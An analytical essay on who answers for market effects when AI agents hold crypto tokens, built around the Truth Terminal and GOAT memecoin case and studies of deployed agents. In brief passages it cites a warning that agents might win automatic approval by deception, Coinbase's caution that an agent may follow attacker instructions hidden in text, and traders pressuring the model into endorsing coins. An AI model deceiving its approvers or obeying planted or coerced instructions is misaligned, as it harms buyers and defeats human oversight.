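# Accountability when semi-autonomous AI agents hold assets and move markets

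## Agents, wallets and the people around them

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues goals by taking actions, such as publishing posts or sending payments. Some agents hold crypto tokens, receive more as gifts from strangers, and post about their holdings on social media. Readers may then buy those tokens and move the price. Many of these agents are semi-autonomous, meaning they make their own choices but a person selects or approves some of those choices before they take effect.

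*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes rapid growth in the number of agents that use crypto. Its most famous example is Truth Terminal, which promoted GOAT, a token held in its wallet. It is hard to settle who should answer for the effect of such promotion on prices, because the words, the money, the software and the token can each come from a different person.

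### From language model to account holder

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it provides an account, money and the ability to act. *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025) describes how ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building crypto agents, does this. The person building the agent writes a character file, which sets the agent's background and posting style and names the company whose model generates the text. A "client" connects the program to a platform such as Twitter or Discord. "Providers" fetch live information, including market data and the contents of the wallet. "Actions" let the program do things other than write text, such as place buy and sell orders.

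When somebody replies to one of the agent's posts, the program sends the model the message, its stored memory of earlier conversations and the fresh data. The program then chooses the action that fits the request and carries it out. Adding a wallet takes one more plugin. Gao and colleagues stress that every part of this is an ordinary program under its user's full control. Whoever runs the agent can rewrite the character file, delete the trading action or switch the agent off.

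A wallet is an account on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The tokens exist only as entries in that ledger, and the wallet stores the keys to them. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, written by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compares the public key to an email address and the private key to a password. Anyone who has the address can send tokens to it, so an agent can end up holding an asset that neither it nor the person running it chose. The private key is the secret number that authorizes transfers out. Nobody can change or replace it, and losing it means losing the assets.

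Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls this key a "bearer asset". As with cash, whoever has it can spend. The network checks only that the signature is valid, so if an agent's server and a person each keep a copy of the key, either can empty the wallet, and the public record will look the same in both cases. The record also shows addresses instead of names. Marino and Juels add that completed transfers generally cannot be reversed. Outsiders have some leverage where crypto meets the ordinary economy, at exchanges that identify their customers and at firms that hold keys for them.

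An agent doesn't have to be given the bare key to a wallet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends wallets with built-in limits: spending caps, lists of approved recipients, a transaction size above which a human must approve, and a way to revoke the agent's access. Someone has to set those limits or decide to go without them, and that choice is useful evidence about who controls the assets.

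### Three things "autonomous" can mean

People who call an agent autonomous may mean that it chooses its own content, that it sends transactions without anyone approving each one, or that nobody can stop it. Arguments about responsibility go wrong when people use evidence for one of these claims to support another.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the two fields, lists the belief that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among the industry's common misconceptions. Companies selling wallets for agents often claim this, saying that a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and survive by itself. The survey separates "intelligence autonomy", meaning action based on the system's own perception and learning, from "execution autonomy", meaning resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown rather than the ability to execute trades. A wallet provides neither,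 because it doesn't make the model more intelligent and an administrator can still turn off the server. It does let an agent trade and pay without a human approving each step, but Allen and colleagues point out that conventional payment systems can offer that automation too.

An agent on an ordinary rented server seems to depend on people who can shut it down. Even if it used its own funds to pay for computing, it would still depend on whoever sold it the computing and whoever supplied the model. Some developers try to build agents without an off switch, and the argument is weaker for those agents.

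An agent can be autonomous in one activity and not in another. A program might trade freely while a person picks every post from a list of drafts, or it might post without review but have no access to the wallet's key. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, classifies agents by whether individual transactions need approval. An "autonomous financial agent" needs none, while a "co-pilot system" waits for confirmation. This distinction is sensible for assessing the risk of theft but less helpful for market effects, because an agent that cannot spend any money may still move a price by posting.

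People also design how an agent's actions are approved. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement, and they treat it as separate from capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult someone before each action. Their scale runs from a user who makes most of the decisions, through one who only approves, to one who only watches. On this view, an agent that acts by itself does so because a person chose a setting that allows it. Someone who approves everything contributes little beyond a signature, unlike someone who shapes a message by picking one draft out of ten. Marino and Juels warn that agents might learn to obtain such automatic approval by deception.

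### Who might answer

In a simple case, somebody creates a token, and that person or someone else sends part of the supply to an agent's wallet. The agent drafts a favorable post, a person publishes it, and readers buy.

The person who published the post is probably the operator, meaning the person or firm that runs the agent and can approve, alter or stop what it does. The developer, who built the underlying model or the agent software, may be the same person, a large company that has never heard of the token, or a group of volunteers who released their code for anyone to use. A company, trust or foundation may also have been set up to own the wallet. Lawyers use "principal" for the person or entity an agent acts for, and either the operator or the entity that owns the wallet could fit that description.

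The token's creator launched it and may have kept some of the supply. A donor gives the agent money or tokens without a contract for a return. The trading platform runs the market and usually earns a fee on each trade, whether the price rises or falls. The social network that carries the posts has a less direct role. Token holders can spread the agent's message, sell into the demand it creates, or lose money by buying late.

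One person can have several of these roles. A donor might create the token, give the agent 5% of it and keep 10%. The gift costs the donor almost nothing, and a favorable post by the agent would raise the value of the donor's 10%. The donor has a clear interest in that post even if there is no contract and nobody pays the agent a fee. An operator who privately holds the token has a similar interest. Deciding who should be held accountable therefore requires knowing what each person held and when they sold, as well as their role.

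### Why small purchases move memecoins

A memecoin is a crypto token based on a joke or trend. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* attributes the value of these coins mainly to market demand and speculation, and notes that they typically have little or no use. Unlike a company's share price, which is at least loosely tied to profits, a memecoin's price depends on attention. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) lists the drivers as community hype, social media activity and celebrity endorsements. An agent with a large following can supply all three.

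The way these tokens trade amplifies the effect. Many are traded through a pool, a program that holds reserves of the token and an established currency and trades with anyone. If the pool holds x units of currency and y tokens, the usual pricing rule keeps x × y constant, and the price of one token is x / y.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain) and 10 million tokens, so the price is 0.0001 SOL per token and the product of the two reserves is 10 billion. A buyer puts in 100 SOL. Ignoring fees, the pool now holds 1,100 SOL, and to keep the product at 10 billion it must hold 9,090,909 tokens, so the buyer receives 909,091. The price rises 21%, to 1,100 / 9,090,909, or 0.000121 SOL. Maymin (2026), in *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens*, works through a similar case with the same result. The percentage increase depends only on the size of the purchase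 relative to the pool. Adding a fraction f of the currency reserve multiplies the price by (1 + f)². In a pool ten times as deep on both sides, the same 100 SOL would raise the price by about 2%.

Market capitalization, the figure that websites display and headlines repeat, is the latest price of one token multiplied by the number in existence. If there are one billion of these tokens, a purchase of 100 SOL raises their market capitalization by 21,000 SOL, from 100,000 to 121,000.

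No holder can collect that sum. Someone who owns 10 million of the tokens outside the pool, worth 1,210 SOL at the new price, would get only about 576 SOL by selling them all at once, and the sale would push the price down by 77%. Something similar happened in February 2026, after an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a person on the internet its entire holding of tokens it had received from strangers, instead of a small tip. The crypto news sites ForkLog and SolanaFloor valued the holding at about $250,000 and about $441,000, respectively. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and got roughly $40,000.

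Mongardini and Mei (2025), in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, found a gap between displayed value and available money across the memecoin market. Of the 34,988 memecoins in their data, 47 reported market capitalizations above $1 billion, and more than half of those 47 had under $1,000 in their pools. Among tokens whose price had more than doubled in three months, they also identified 72 episodes in which at most a handful of buyers raised a price sharply with very little trading. The median amount spent was $54, and half of the episodes raised the price by more than 500%.

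### How a pump and dump works

In a pump and dump, someone raises an asset's price by promotion or trading and then sells to the buyers this attracts. In the same pool, our first buyer has spent 100 SOL and, with no fees, would get exactly 100 SOL back by selling immediately. Suppose a second person sees the rising price, or reads an enthusiastic post, and also buys with 100 SOL. The price is now 44% above where it began. The first buyer sells and receives 118 SOL, and the second buyer's tokens would now fetch 82 SOL. The first buyer has gained the 18 SOL that the second has lost, and the token is no more useful than before.

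On pump.fun, the main site for launching memecoins on Solana, anyone can create a token in seconds. New tokens start on a similar pricing formula, called a bonding curve. Gafarov (2026), in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, recorded 200,443 launches there in 88 hours of September 2026. Of the launches with complete records, 53% never attracted more than 1 SOL. The SOL on a curve comes from its buyers, so early buyers' profits come from later buyers. Wallets that repeatedly acted together bought earlier than others and took out more cash, while late buyers as a group lost money.

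Mongardini and Mei looked for pump-and-dumps directly, again among the tokens that had more than doubled. They required a price rise of over 50% within a day, a surge in trading volume, and then a fall of over 30% as trading dried up. They found 91 cases in 60 tokens, with a median rise of 144% and a median fall of 56%. But honest enthusiasm that fades by the next morning can produce the same price pattern, and so can a post from an agent that had no plan to sell anything.

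### Causing, answering and paying

Causation concerns what made the price move. In the pool example, one can calculate that the purchase of 100 SOL raised the price by 21%. It is harder to establish whether a post caused the purchase, since the buyer may have acted on something else. One can also trace the causes further back, to the operator who published the post or the donor whose gift gave the agent something to write about.

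Accountability means having to explain what happened, disclose the relevant facts and face other people's judgment. An operator may owe buyers an account of who approved a post and who held the token, even if no court would order a payment. Liability means having to pay or be punished under a legal rule. Most rules against fraud and manipulation require a guilty state of mind as well as an effect. Other rules make one party pay for another's wrong because of their relationship, so an entity that owns a wallet might be liable for a price move it did nothing to cause.

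The Lobstar Wilde transfer shows how much easier causation can be to establish than the other two. The recipient's sale pushed the price down, and publicity about the blunder then pushed it up again. Someone presumably bought high and lost money as a result, but it's hard to name anyone who set out to move the price. Trading records can't resolve this, because they show who traded and in what order but not intent. For that reason, Gafarov declined to call any group of wallets manipulative, even with nearly 16 million trades to work with.

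## The Truth Terminal case: who did what when GOAT rose

Truth Terminal is an account on X whose posts come from a language model. Andy Ayrey, whom The Information describes as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, trained the model and runs the account. In October 2024 the account endorsed Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a memecoin that someone had just created. GOAT's market capitalization eventually passed $1 billion, and journalists began calling the agent the first AI millionaire.

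Most of the people involved acted in public through time-stamped posts, which show who did what and in what order. The main exception is Ayrey's choice of which answer to publish when the model could have given several. He made that choice in private, and everything known about it comes from him.

### Training the model

In March 2024 Ayrey opened a website called Infinite Backrooms, where two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model talked to each other endlessly. He told the online magazine Pirate Wires that odd things happened across some 9,000 of these conversations. In one, the two copies made up a religion about goatse, an obscene shock image from the early web. Ayrey thought the idea was likely to spread, and wrote a mock-scholarly paper about it with Claude as co-author. *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a timeline from the crypto news site Blockworks, dates the paper to 20 April.

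He then took Llama 70b, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and trained it further on his own material. Accounts of that material differ. *Truth Terminal*, an online reconstruction of the events, lists about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations plus the paper. In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) mentions Ayrey's own conversations with Claude. According to Ayrey's account in Pirate Wires, he meant to build a copy of himself but made a coding error, so most of the data came from moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse.

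These versions may all be partly right. In each, Ayrey chose the data, and the model already tended to bring up goatse when training ended. A model trained on a paper about goatse will probably mention it sooner or later without any trigger. The reconstruction nevertheless treats the account's first mention of the image, in early July, as the awakening of a "sleeper agent", a model with hidden behavior that some trigger sets off. Anthropic and Meta supplied the underlying models, and nothing suggests that either had a part in what followed.

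The account's first post, on 17 June 2024, was "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths", according to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024). Pirate Wires puts the launch in July, which must be a mistake. The model posts by writing a "twitter post" command, followed by the text, in a simulated command line.

A person filtered the model's output before readers saw it, although nothing in that arrangement required one. In mid-July, three months before GOAT existed, Ayrey said publicly that he did this filtering and that "there's no unsupervised posting yet".

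### Andreessen's grant and the first talk of a token

On 8 July Ayrey posted an image of what the model had told him it would do with $5 million. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, shared it with a call to free Truth Terminal, and a public negotiation followed. The account asked for $10,000 to $15,000 for adjustments to the model and another $20,000 to $30,000 as financial security "in case I get locked up", according to Squiffs in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. Andreessen agreed to a one-time grant of $50,000 in bitcoin.

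Ayrey was involved in the payment. In *This AI Just Changed Investing Forever*, the newsletter Moneycessity quotes him confirming that the bitcoin address the account had sent was real, and admitting that he had helped the model trim the word "reflections" from the end of it. According to the reconstruction, the money went to Ayrey's own wallet. If so, the agent "received" the grant only in the sense that Ayrey held it on the agent's behalf.

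The model also talked about launching a token in the same exchange. Squiffs quotes it as proposing to sell only to people who had interacted with the account enough, and users promptly began replying to the account in bulk, hoping to qualify. Over the next three months, the account mentioned a planned token, $TRUTH, in only one post. Lazar adds that Ayrey signaled in August that he planned something similar. So by October, many crypto traders were already watching the account and waiting for a coin.

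Andreessen's part in GOAT looks small. He gave the account money and a much larger audience, but he did so three months before the token existed, and Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) reports that he has denied owning GOAT or having any connection to it. He also had nothing to gain from what the agent posted about the asset he donated, because its posts were not going to move the price of bitcoin. The people who later sent it memecoins stood to gain if it posted favorably about those coins.

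### The night of 10 October

According to the reconstruction, Truth Terminal posted about an imaginary new species, Goatseus Maximus, at 10:11 p.m. on 10 October. At 11:17 p.m. a crypto enthusiast on X replied with a link to a new token of that name. At 1:16 a.m. Ayrey asked the account whether it endorsed the token and whether it would buy any. At 1:28 a.m. the account answered that it endorsed the token.

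Nobody has publicly identified GOAT's creator. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) attributes the coin to an anonymous developer on the launch site pump.fun, and Ayrey has denied creating it. Know Your Meme treats the creator and the person who posted the link as the same user, which may be right, though someone else could have posted the link. Someone would probably have launched a goatse coin eventually. Lazar points out that swarms of bots on X do nothing but spot popular memes and push coins based on them, and that another AI account, Fi, had already had a coin launched in its honor.

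By the reconstruction's own timeline, the model endorsed GOAT twelve minutes after Ayrey, its operator, asked at 1:16 for its opinion of the token. Several journalists overlooked that question. The Information wrote that the bot hyped the coin without any prompting from Ayrey, and Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* called the endorsement an "apparently independent choice". Ayrey later told the BBC (October 2025) that he had asked the model repeatedly whether it endorsed the token, looked across its possible answers, and approved the post.

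Others besides Ayrey asked the agent about GOAT. Squiffs reports that traders who had already bought the token coaxed the agent into discussing it, and that this led up to a post endorsing GOAT as "a funny meme that has people excited". These traders had a financial interest in what the agent said. They could mention the token to the model as often as they liked, and the model had no way to distinguish fans from people about to sell.

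GOAT started at a market capitalization of about $4,000 and had reached $19 million when Squiffs wrote. The reconstruction dates the surge from the endorsement, and the timing fits. But the token had already been on sale for at least two hours to an audience that had been waiting since July, and some of those buyers would have bought without the endorsement. The reconstruction also cites 21 October, when a coin called $Russell rose 30% within hours of a brief endorsement. This is some evidence that the endorsements raised prices, although memecoins often move that much for no visible reason.

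### Choosing among the model's answers

A language model can reply differently to the same question because, at each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Ayrey calls these alternative replies "branches". According to the reconstruction, he had made unlikely words more common in his earlier models' output by raising a setting called temperature. If he did the same here, the branches would have varied widely.

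In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Agnew interviewed Ayrey for the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization. Ayrey said of the bot, "I select branches", and described picking out the salient parts, generating continuations from them, and working his way down toward whatever was new. This is closer to editing the bot's output than to checking it. Lazar describes a lighter role, in which Ayrey removed racist posts and chose which messages the account would reply to, but otherwise let the model post freely. The two descriptions could both be accurate, for different days or different posts.

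The effect of choosing among the model's answers depends on how often it would have endorsed GOAT without that selection. If one answer in ten endorsed it, someone who generated ten answers would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one endorsement, and someone who generated thirty would have about a 96% chance. The model would still have written every word of the published post, but the person choosing would have mostly made the decision to endorse. If nine answers in ten endorsed GOAT, that person would have done little beyond allowing the post to be published.

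Ayrey's reply to users who complained about the stream of token promotion is one clue about which of these is nearer the truth. In a post that Squiffs quotes, he wrote that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", and that he would have to rethink how the account handled mentions. Taken at face value, this means that Ayrey could not have changed the subject by choosing among drafts, because every draft was an advertisement. It also means that he could see this before the drafts went out, that he could change what the model read, and that he could have posted nothing for a while.

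However, the remark probably describes the days after traders had flooded the account with messages, and the model may have been less one-sided when Ayrey first asked about GOAT. The drafts he rejected that night would show whether it was, but he does not seem to have published them.

Ayrey told Agnew he was unsure whether the agent was the model, the ideas in it, or the bot. He also said the model had persuaded him, by being funny, to do things on its behalf. I see no reason to doubt that he felt this way, and people do get carried along by their own projects.

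 Whether approving a post makes it the operator's own statement in law is a separate matter, which the section on control takes up.

### A spelling mistake and a 60% fall

Early coverage mostly told buyers that no human was involved. Squiffs described a profile "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence", but also noted that it still had operators. The Block wrote that Ayrey had built an AI that could post "without human intervention". The reported lack of human involvement seems to have been part of the coin's appeal. Blockworks' timeline suggests that investors could justify buying GOAT over millions of other memecoins because AI agents had spent months bringing it about.

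On 20 October the account misspelled "groups" as "grouops". Followers decided that a human must be typing, and holders sold. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that GOAT fell nearly 60%, to $0.21, before recovering to $0.39. The followers' reasoning was poor, because language models do misspell words, and Ayrey explained that this one's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter. Perfect spelling wouldn't have shown that nobody was approving the posts, either. But buyers evidently cared a great deal about who was writing, so anything Ayrey said about it could move the price.

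He put out a statement during the turmoil, which ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* gives in translation. He said he held 1.25 million GOAT, all given to him by others, and had passed some tokens on to friends and AI researchers. He said he had made no trades since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the system worked for that to be fair. He managed Truth Terminal's wallet and said he would transfer it to a trust or similar entity, leaving its holdings alone until a transparent governance process was in place. He hoped to benefit from the token, but added that trading on inside knowledge would go against his integrity.

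This disclosure was more than most people around memecoins offer, but it came about ten days after the endorsement, and people who bought GOAT in between had no such notice of his stake. It also leaves out when he received the tokens. If he received them before 1:16 a.m. on 11 October, he was asking the model about an asset he owned.

Ayrey was less forthcoming about the posts in the statement. The Defiant quotes him as saying that Truth Terminal "writes all of its own tweets" and that he does not "inject messaging into its prompting". The first claim could be true even if he chose among drafts, since the model wrote them all. The second is harder to reconcile with his having asked the model about GOAT by name. He may have meant only that he gave it no hidden instructions, and thought anyone could have asked it the same question in public. A buyer who read the statement would still not have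 learned that he selected and approved the account's posts.

Some writers were sceptical of the account's autonomy from the start. In its timeline, Blockworks calls the posts a "somewhat human-guided stream of consciousness" and guesses, without offering evidence, that Ayrey nudged the account toward Andreessen. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* describes the events as "AI theater", with promoters pitching their coins to the model and an audience that could get rich if the model repeated the right name. Lazar calls Ayrey "the agent's agent" because the agent could act only through him.

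The sceptics are right about publication and payments. Their case about content is weaker, because the account had been posting about goatse for three months before anyone created a coin based on it, and those posts don't look staged to benefit GOAT. "Theatre" is a fair word for an arrangement in which the model generates posts and someone else decides which ones to publish.

### Gifts, and some trades

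The agent got a Solana wallet because an X user asked it for an address to send GOAT to, and the account replied with one. Other people then sent their own tokens. Blockworks compares the wallet to a billboard, because anyone promoting a coin could send some to the address, where people checking the holdings would see its name. By late October, the wallet held more than 300 different tokens, most of them worthless.

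One of these, SCOOP, began when fans searched the old Backrooms logs and found a passage outlining a memecoin that would give half its supply to its inventor. Somebody created the coin and sent half the supply to the wallet. That half was worth over $7 million on paper one morning and $4.4 million later the same day. The section on securities law covers whether such gifts count as payment for promotion.

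Blockchain records show that nearly all of the agent's GOAT came from a trade, although most reports say that it was a gift as well. ChainCatcher's *What does Truth Terminal's wallet contain* (2024) found that on 13 October, two days after the endorsement, somebody used the wallet to exchange 500 million units of a different token, which the article calls "fake" GOAT, for 1.86 million of the real one. The wallet held 1.93 million GOAT in total. The "fake" GOAT was presumably an earlier gift.

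The same article reports two purchases on 24 October, of 2 SOL each, in the new tokens Baxter and GOATGOSPEL. According to IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, Ayrey promised on 21 October to leave the holdings alone. The purchases were trivial in size but are hard to reconcile with that promise.

The model didn't make these trades by itself. Blockworks wrote in late October that it could not yet sign transactions, and Ayrey spoke that week of a "strong pull" toward giving it that ability, which implies that it didn't have it yet. Ayrey is the obvious candidate for having made the trades, since he said he managed the wallet, but this can't be confirmed from the ledger because anyone with a copy of the private key could have made them.

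### What the holdings were worth

GOAT's market capitalization was above $150 million by 14 October and above $300 million six days after launch. On 24 October Binance, a large crypto exchange, began offering futures on GOAT that let traders bet up to 75 times their stake. The capitalization later approached $900 million, and The Block reported a 17% drop the next day. Pirate Wires puts the peak at $1.3 billion, after which the price fell back. Much of that rise came after the agent's first endorsement, when exchanges, journalists and traders were also affecting demand.

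At ChainCatcher's prices on 25 October, the agent's 1.93 million GOAT tokens were worth $1.35 million, about 6% of a wallet valued at over $20 million. "Fake" GOAT accounted for almost half of the wallet's value, and PlanetAI for another quarter. The wallet held nearly 80% of all PlanetAI, a coin with a total market capitalization of $7.2 million. Nobody could have sold that stake for anything close to the $5.8 million displayed.

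Fartcoin, which also grew out of the agent's posts, became the most valuable gift. Its value rose from $40,000 to $25 million, according to CoinGape's *Truth Terminal’s Fartcoin Soars 62,400%, Hits $25M Holdings*. *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* (Vasileva, 2025) reports that by January 2025 the portfolio contained over 500 tokens with a paper value of $43 million, more than $25 million of which was a single donated token called BORI.

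| Date | Paper value of the agent's holdings | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | About $656,000 | Arkham |
| 25 October 2024 | Over $20 million | ChainCatcher |
| 23 January 2025 | $43 million | Vasileva |
| Peak | About $50 million, or $66 million | BBC (October 2025) |

The BBC gives both of those peak figures, but neither matches a dated count of the wallet's holdings. They may refer to different days, or one may include tokens that the other leaves out. A few thinly traded coins can change the value of holdings like these by tens of millions of dollars. The sums that people actually received for tokens would be a better guide, but they are mostly unknown.

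### The hack, the sale and the foundation

In October 2024 a hacker took over Ayrey's own account. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the culprit was a man in Australia who was "rugging" people (promoting a token and then disappearing with the buyers' money) and who gambled away the proceeds in online casinos. A post under Ayrey's name might now come from him or from a thief, and followers had learned to trade within minutes on posts from both his account and Truth Terminal's.

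Promoters also kept pressuring the agent. It once posted about a token after somebody threatened to throw the agent into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced its dealings with crypto. The filter is good evidence that he had the power to limit the promotion all along, although he may not have known in the first days how to do it without breaking the account.

In January 2025 Ayrey announced a sale of 15 million Fartcoin (about $22 million at Vasileva's price of $1.45) from the agent's wallet. He arranged it privately, with a buyer who was supposed to hold the tokens long term, because selling on the open market would have sharply lowered the price. He also planned to increase the agent's holding of GOAT. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% as Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN for Goatseus Maximus* reports that within 24 hours GOAT was up 16% and Fartcoin down by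 about as much.

A large trader also swapped $1.2 million of Fartcoin for GOAT shortly after the announcement, and many observers suspected a link to Truth Terminal, so the news may not explain the whole move. Still, the market was reacting this time to the operator's plans for the assets much more than to the model's posts. CoinGape adds that Ayrey was likely to donate his own GOAT to the agent, and he still held GOAT when he announced a plan to buy more.

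Ayrey set up the foundation he had promised, the Truth Collective, the same month. Pirate Wires describes it as a way for the AI to enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. Vasileva mentions a council and a roadmap, and explains that lawyers wanted a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with an enormous tax bill on their paper value. The foundation provides a legal entity to hold the assets. It did not exist when the account endorsed GOAT, so it can't have made or approved that decision.

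### How much depends on Ayrey's word

No lawsuit or regulatory action over Truth Terminal or GOAT was publicly known as of early December 2026. Ayrey has therefore never had to hand over the model's logs, and nobody has had to testify about who created the token or when they sold.

Outsiders can check the posts, their times and the movements of tokens between addresses, but not how often Ayrey asked about GOAT, how many answers he saw, what the rejected ones said, or who gave him his 1.25 million tokens and when. The interviews with the BBC, Pirate Wires and the Collective Intelligence Project count as one source on these points because all three rely on Ayrey's recollections. Most of the crypto press was quoting his posts on X.

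Ayrey had an interest in how the story was told. While GOAT was rising, he held the token, and an AI that seemed independent was worth more to holders. He later founded Upward Spiral, a research lab that trains AI models to take on "pro-social" values and attracts much of its interest through Truth Terminal's fame. But Ayrey himself is the source of several of the most awkward facts, including the supervised posting, the branches and his control of the wallet, and people don't usually invent details that make them look more responsible.

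The token's creator has said nothing. They may have kept a large share of the supply and sold it to the buyers the endorsement attracted, or they may have sold too early and made very little. Blockworks found that the ten largest holders had only about 10% of the tokens in late October, but that figure would not include anyone who had already sold.

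## What records of deployed agents show

Truth Terminal is only one agent, and an unusual one. To find out what is typical, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, examined agents that claim to invest money. They used blockchain records, mostly from October 2024 to November 2025, and interviewed core contributors to ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol, two systems for building agents. Virtuals Protocol is a launchpad where developers create an agent and issue a token for it. Two of the three authors work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, which may be why they call the market immature rather than flawed, even though their figures on it are unfavorable.

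### Few of the agents trade

The researchers started with about 1,900 AI-branded tokens from the price tracker CoinGecko and 182 ventures from the fundraising database Messari. They kept the 1,035 that ran on decentralized finance (blockchain programs for trading and lending without a bank or broker), existed mainly to invest or give investment advice, and presented themselves as using AI. They then picked ten, favoring the largest of each type, so the results may not hold for less prominent projects.

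Only three of the ten traded actively with pooled money: Axelrod, Alpha Arena and the agent of the ai16z fund. Two followed passive strategies such as lending out their users' tokens. The other five, including Truth Terminal, gave advice or simulated trades.

The interviews suggest smaller projects trade even less. More than 17,000 agents had launched on Virtuals by September 2025, but its team said there were "not a ton that are advanced execution level". The ElizaOS team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. These statements are fairly credible because people who build agent software have little reason to understate what it can do. However, they describe the agents of 2025, and newer models may trade better. Most of these agents could therefore move a market only through their posts or through tokens sold under their names.

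### Who made a given trade

Four of the ten projects had public wallet addresses, so anyone could list their transactions, but Yu and colleagues could not tell whether software or a person had started each one. ElizaOS is open source, but outsiders can't check which plugins an operator has installed.

Even a trade that the program did execute may have been someone else's idea. CoinDesk (2024) reported that ai16z held more than $22 million of users' tokens at the end of December, and that people who owned enough of ai16z's own token could pitch investments to the bot. That arrangement would not stop a holder from recommending a coin they already owned. The ledger would record the purchase by ai16z but not the pitch.

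*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines a marketplace where agents offer people paid tasks. Posts through the marketplace's software channel need not come from an AI, because a person can use the same access key, but their timing gives some clues about automation. The median gap between these posts was four minutes, compared with 34 minutes for posts through the website, and one account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. That is too fast for a person to type each task between posts, but a person could have written the whole list beforehand and then run a script to post it.

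On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, it is also hard to tell what agents post by themselves from what their operators inject. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate the two, partly by how irregular each account is. A batch of 118 identical posts announcing "No more humans" came entirely from the most irregular accounts, so people were probably behind it. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, analyzed 2.19 million posts by 175,036 agents over 61 days and found that most of the activity served a system for minting tokens rather than conversation. Counting agents or posts is therefore a poor way to estimate how many independent decision-makers are in a market.

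An exchange that knows who its customers are has better records. On 22 October 2026 Coinbase, a large US crypto exchange, announced that customers could let outside AI tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok trade crypto, stocks and derivatives for them. *Coinbase Now Lets AI Agents Trade in Your Crypto Account* (Daodu, 2026) reports that customers log in, choose which portfolios the agent may use, and can preview orders before they execute or disconnect the agent at any time. Coinbase advises giving the agent a separate portfolio with limited funds, because it might misread a vague instruction or follow one that an attacker has hidden in text it reads.

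Daodu concludes that these safeguards leave most of the risk with the customer. This is a journalist's interpretation, and it covers the customer's own losses, not who would be accountable to other traders if an agent's orders distorted a price. But Coinbase knows who owns the account, and presumably keeps a log of who connected the agent and when.

### What the agents' tokens were worth

Many of these agents have their own token, separate from the assets they manage (their treasury). Yu and colleagues compared the two for ten agents, dividing the token's peak market capitalization by the treasury's peak value. The ratio was above 10 for eight of the ten agents, while a similar ratio is below 1 for established decentralized finance projects.

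| Agent | Token's peak market capitalization | Treasury's peak value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | $2.7 billion | $23.0 million | 118 |
| Vader AI | $142.6 million | $27,470 | 5,193 |
| Axelrod | $22.7 million | $2,244 | 10,112 |
| kotopia | $1.11 million | $1.07 million | 1.04 |

The paper puts the ratios for both Vader AI and Axelrod above 10,000, but its own figures support that only for Axelrod. The ratios are rough, because market capitalization overstates what anyone could collect and most treasuries peaked days or weeks after their tokens did. Still, Axelrod never managed assets worth more than a few thousand dollars, and buyers at one point valued its token at $22.7 million, so they can't have been paying for its holdings. They may have been betting on future profits or, more likely, on other people's enthusiasm. Most of the ElizaOS tokens peaked within a few weeks of each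 other around the start of 2025, which suggests that the fashion for AI agents affected prices more than anything a particular agent did.

Yu and colleagues then estimated profits and losses for 11 agents on Solana and the 925,323 wallets that had held their tokens. By the end of February 2026, the agents' treasuries were up $34.3 million and the token holders were down $191.7 million. The two groups held different assets and their results didn't rise and fall together, so these totals don't show that money passed from the public to the agents. Truth Terminal's treasury, for example, showed a loss while holders of its token were $24.1 million ahead.

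The holders' total also depends heavily on one project. Aiccelerate DAO had about 1% of the wallets but $166 million of the $191.7 million in losses, an average of $16,614 per wallet. A single wallet accounts for $56.7 million of that. The method may have exaggerated such losses because it treats any increase in a wallet's balance as a purchase at that day's median price. A founder who received free tokens near the peak and kept them would appear to have lost a lot of money. Similarly, if somebody gives Truth Terminal a coin that later collapses, its treasury shows a trading loss even though it paid nothing for the coin.

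The median wallet lost $3.93 on ai16z and one cent on Truth Terminal, and broke even on two smaller agents. About 62% of wallets lost money, while the top 1% of profitable wallets (2,590 wallets) took 81.4% of the gains. Their owners would be the first people to question about promotion and early access, although some may simply have bought early and been lucky.

### Who loses when an agent's wallet does

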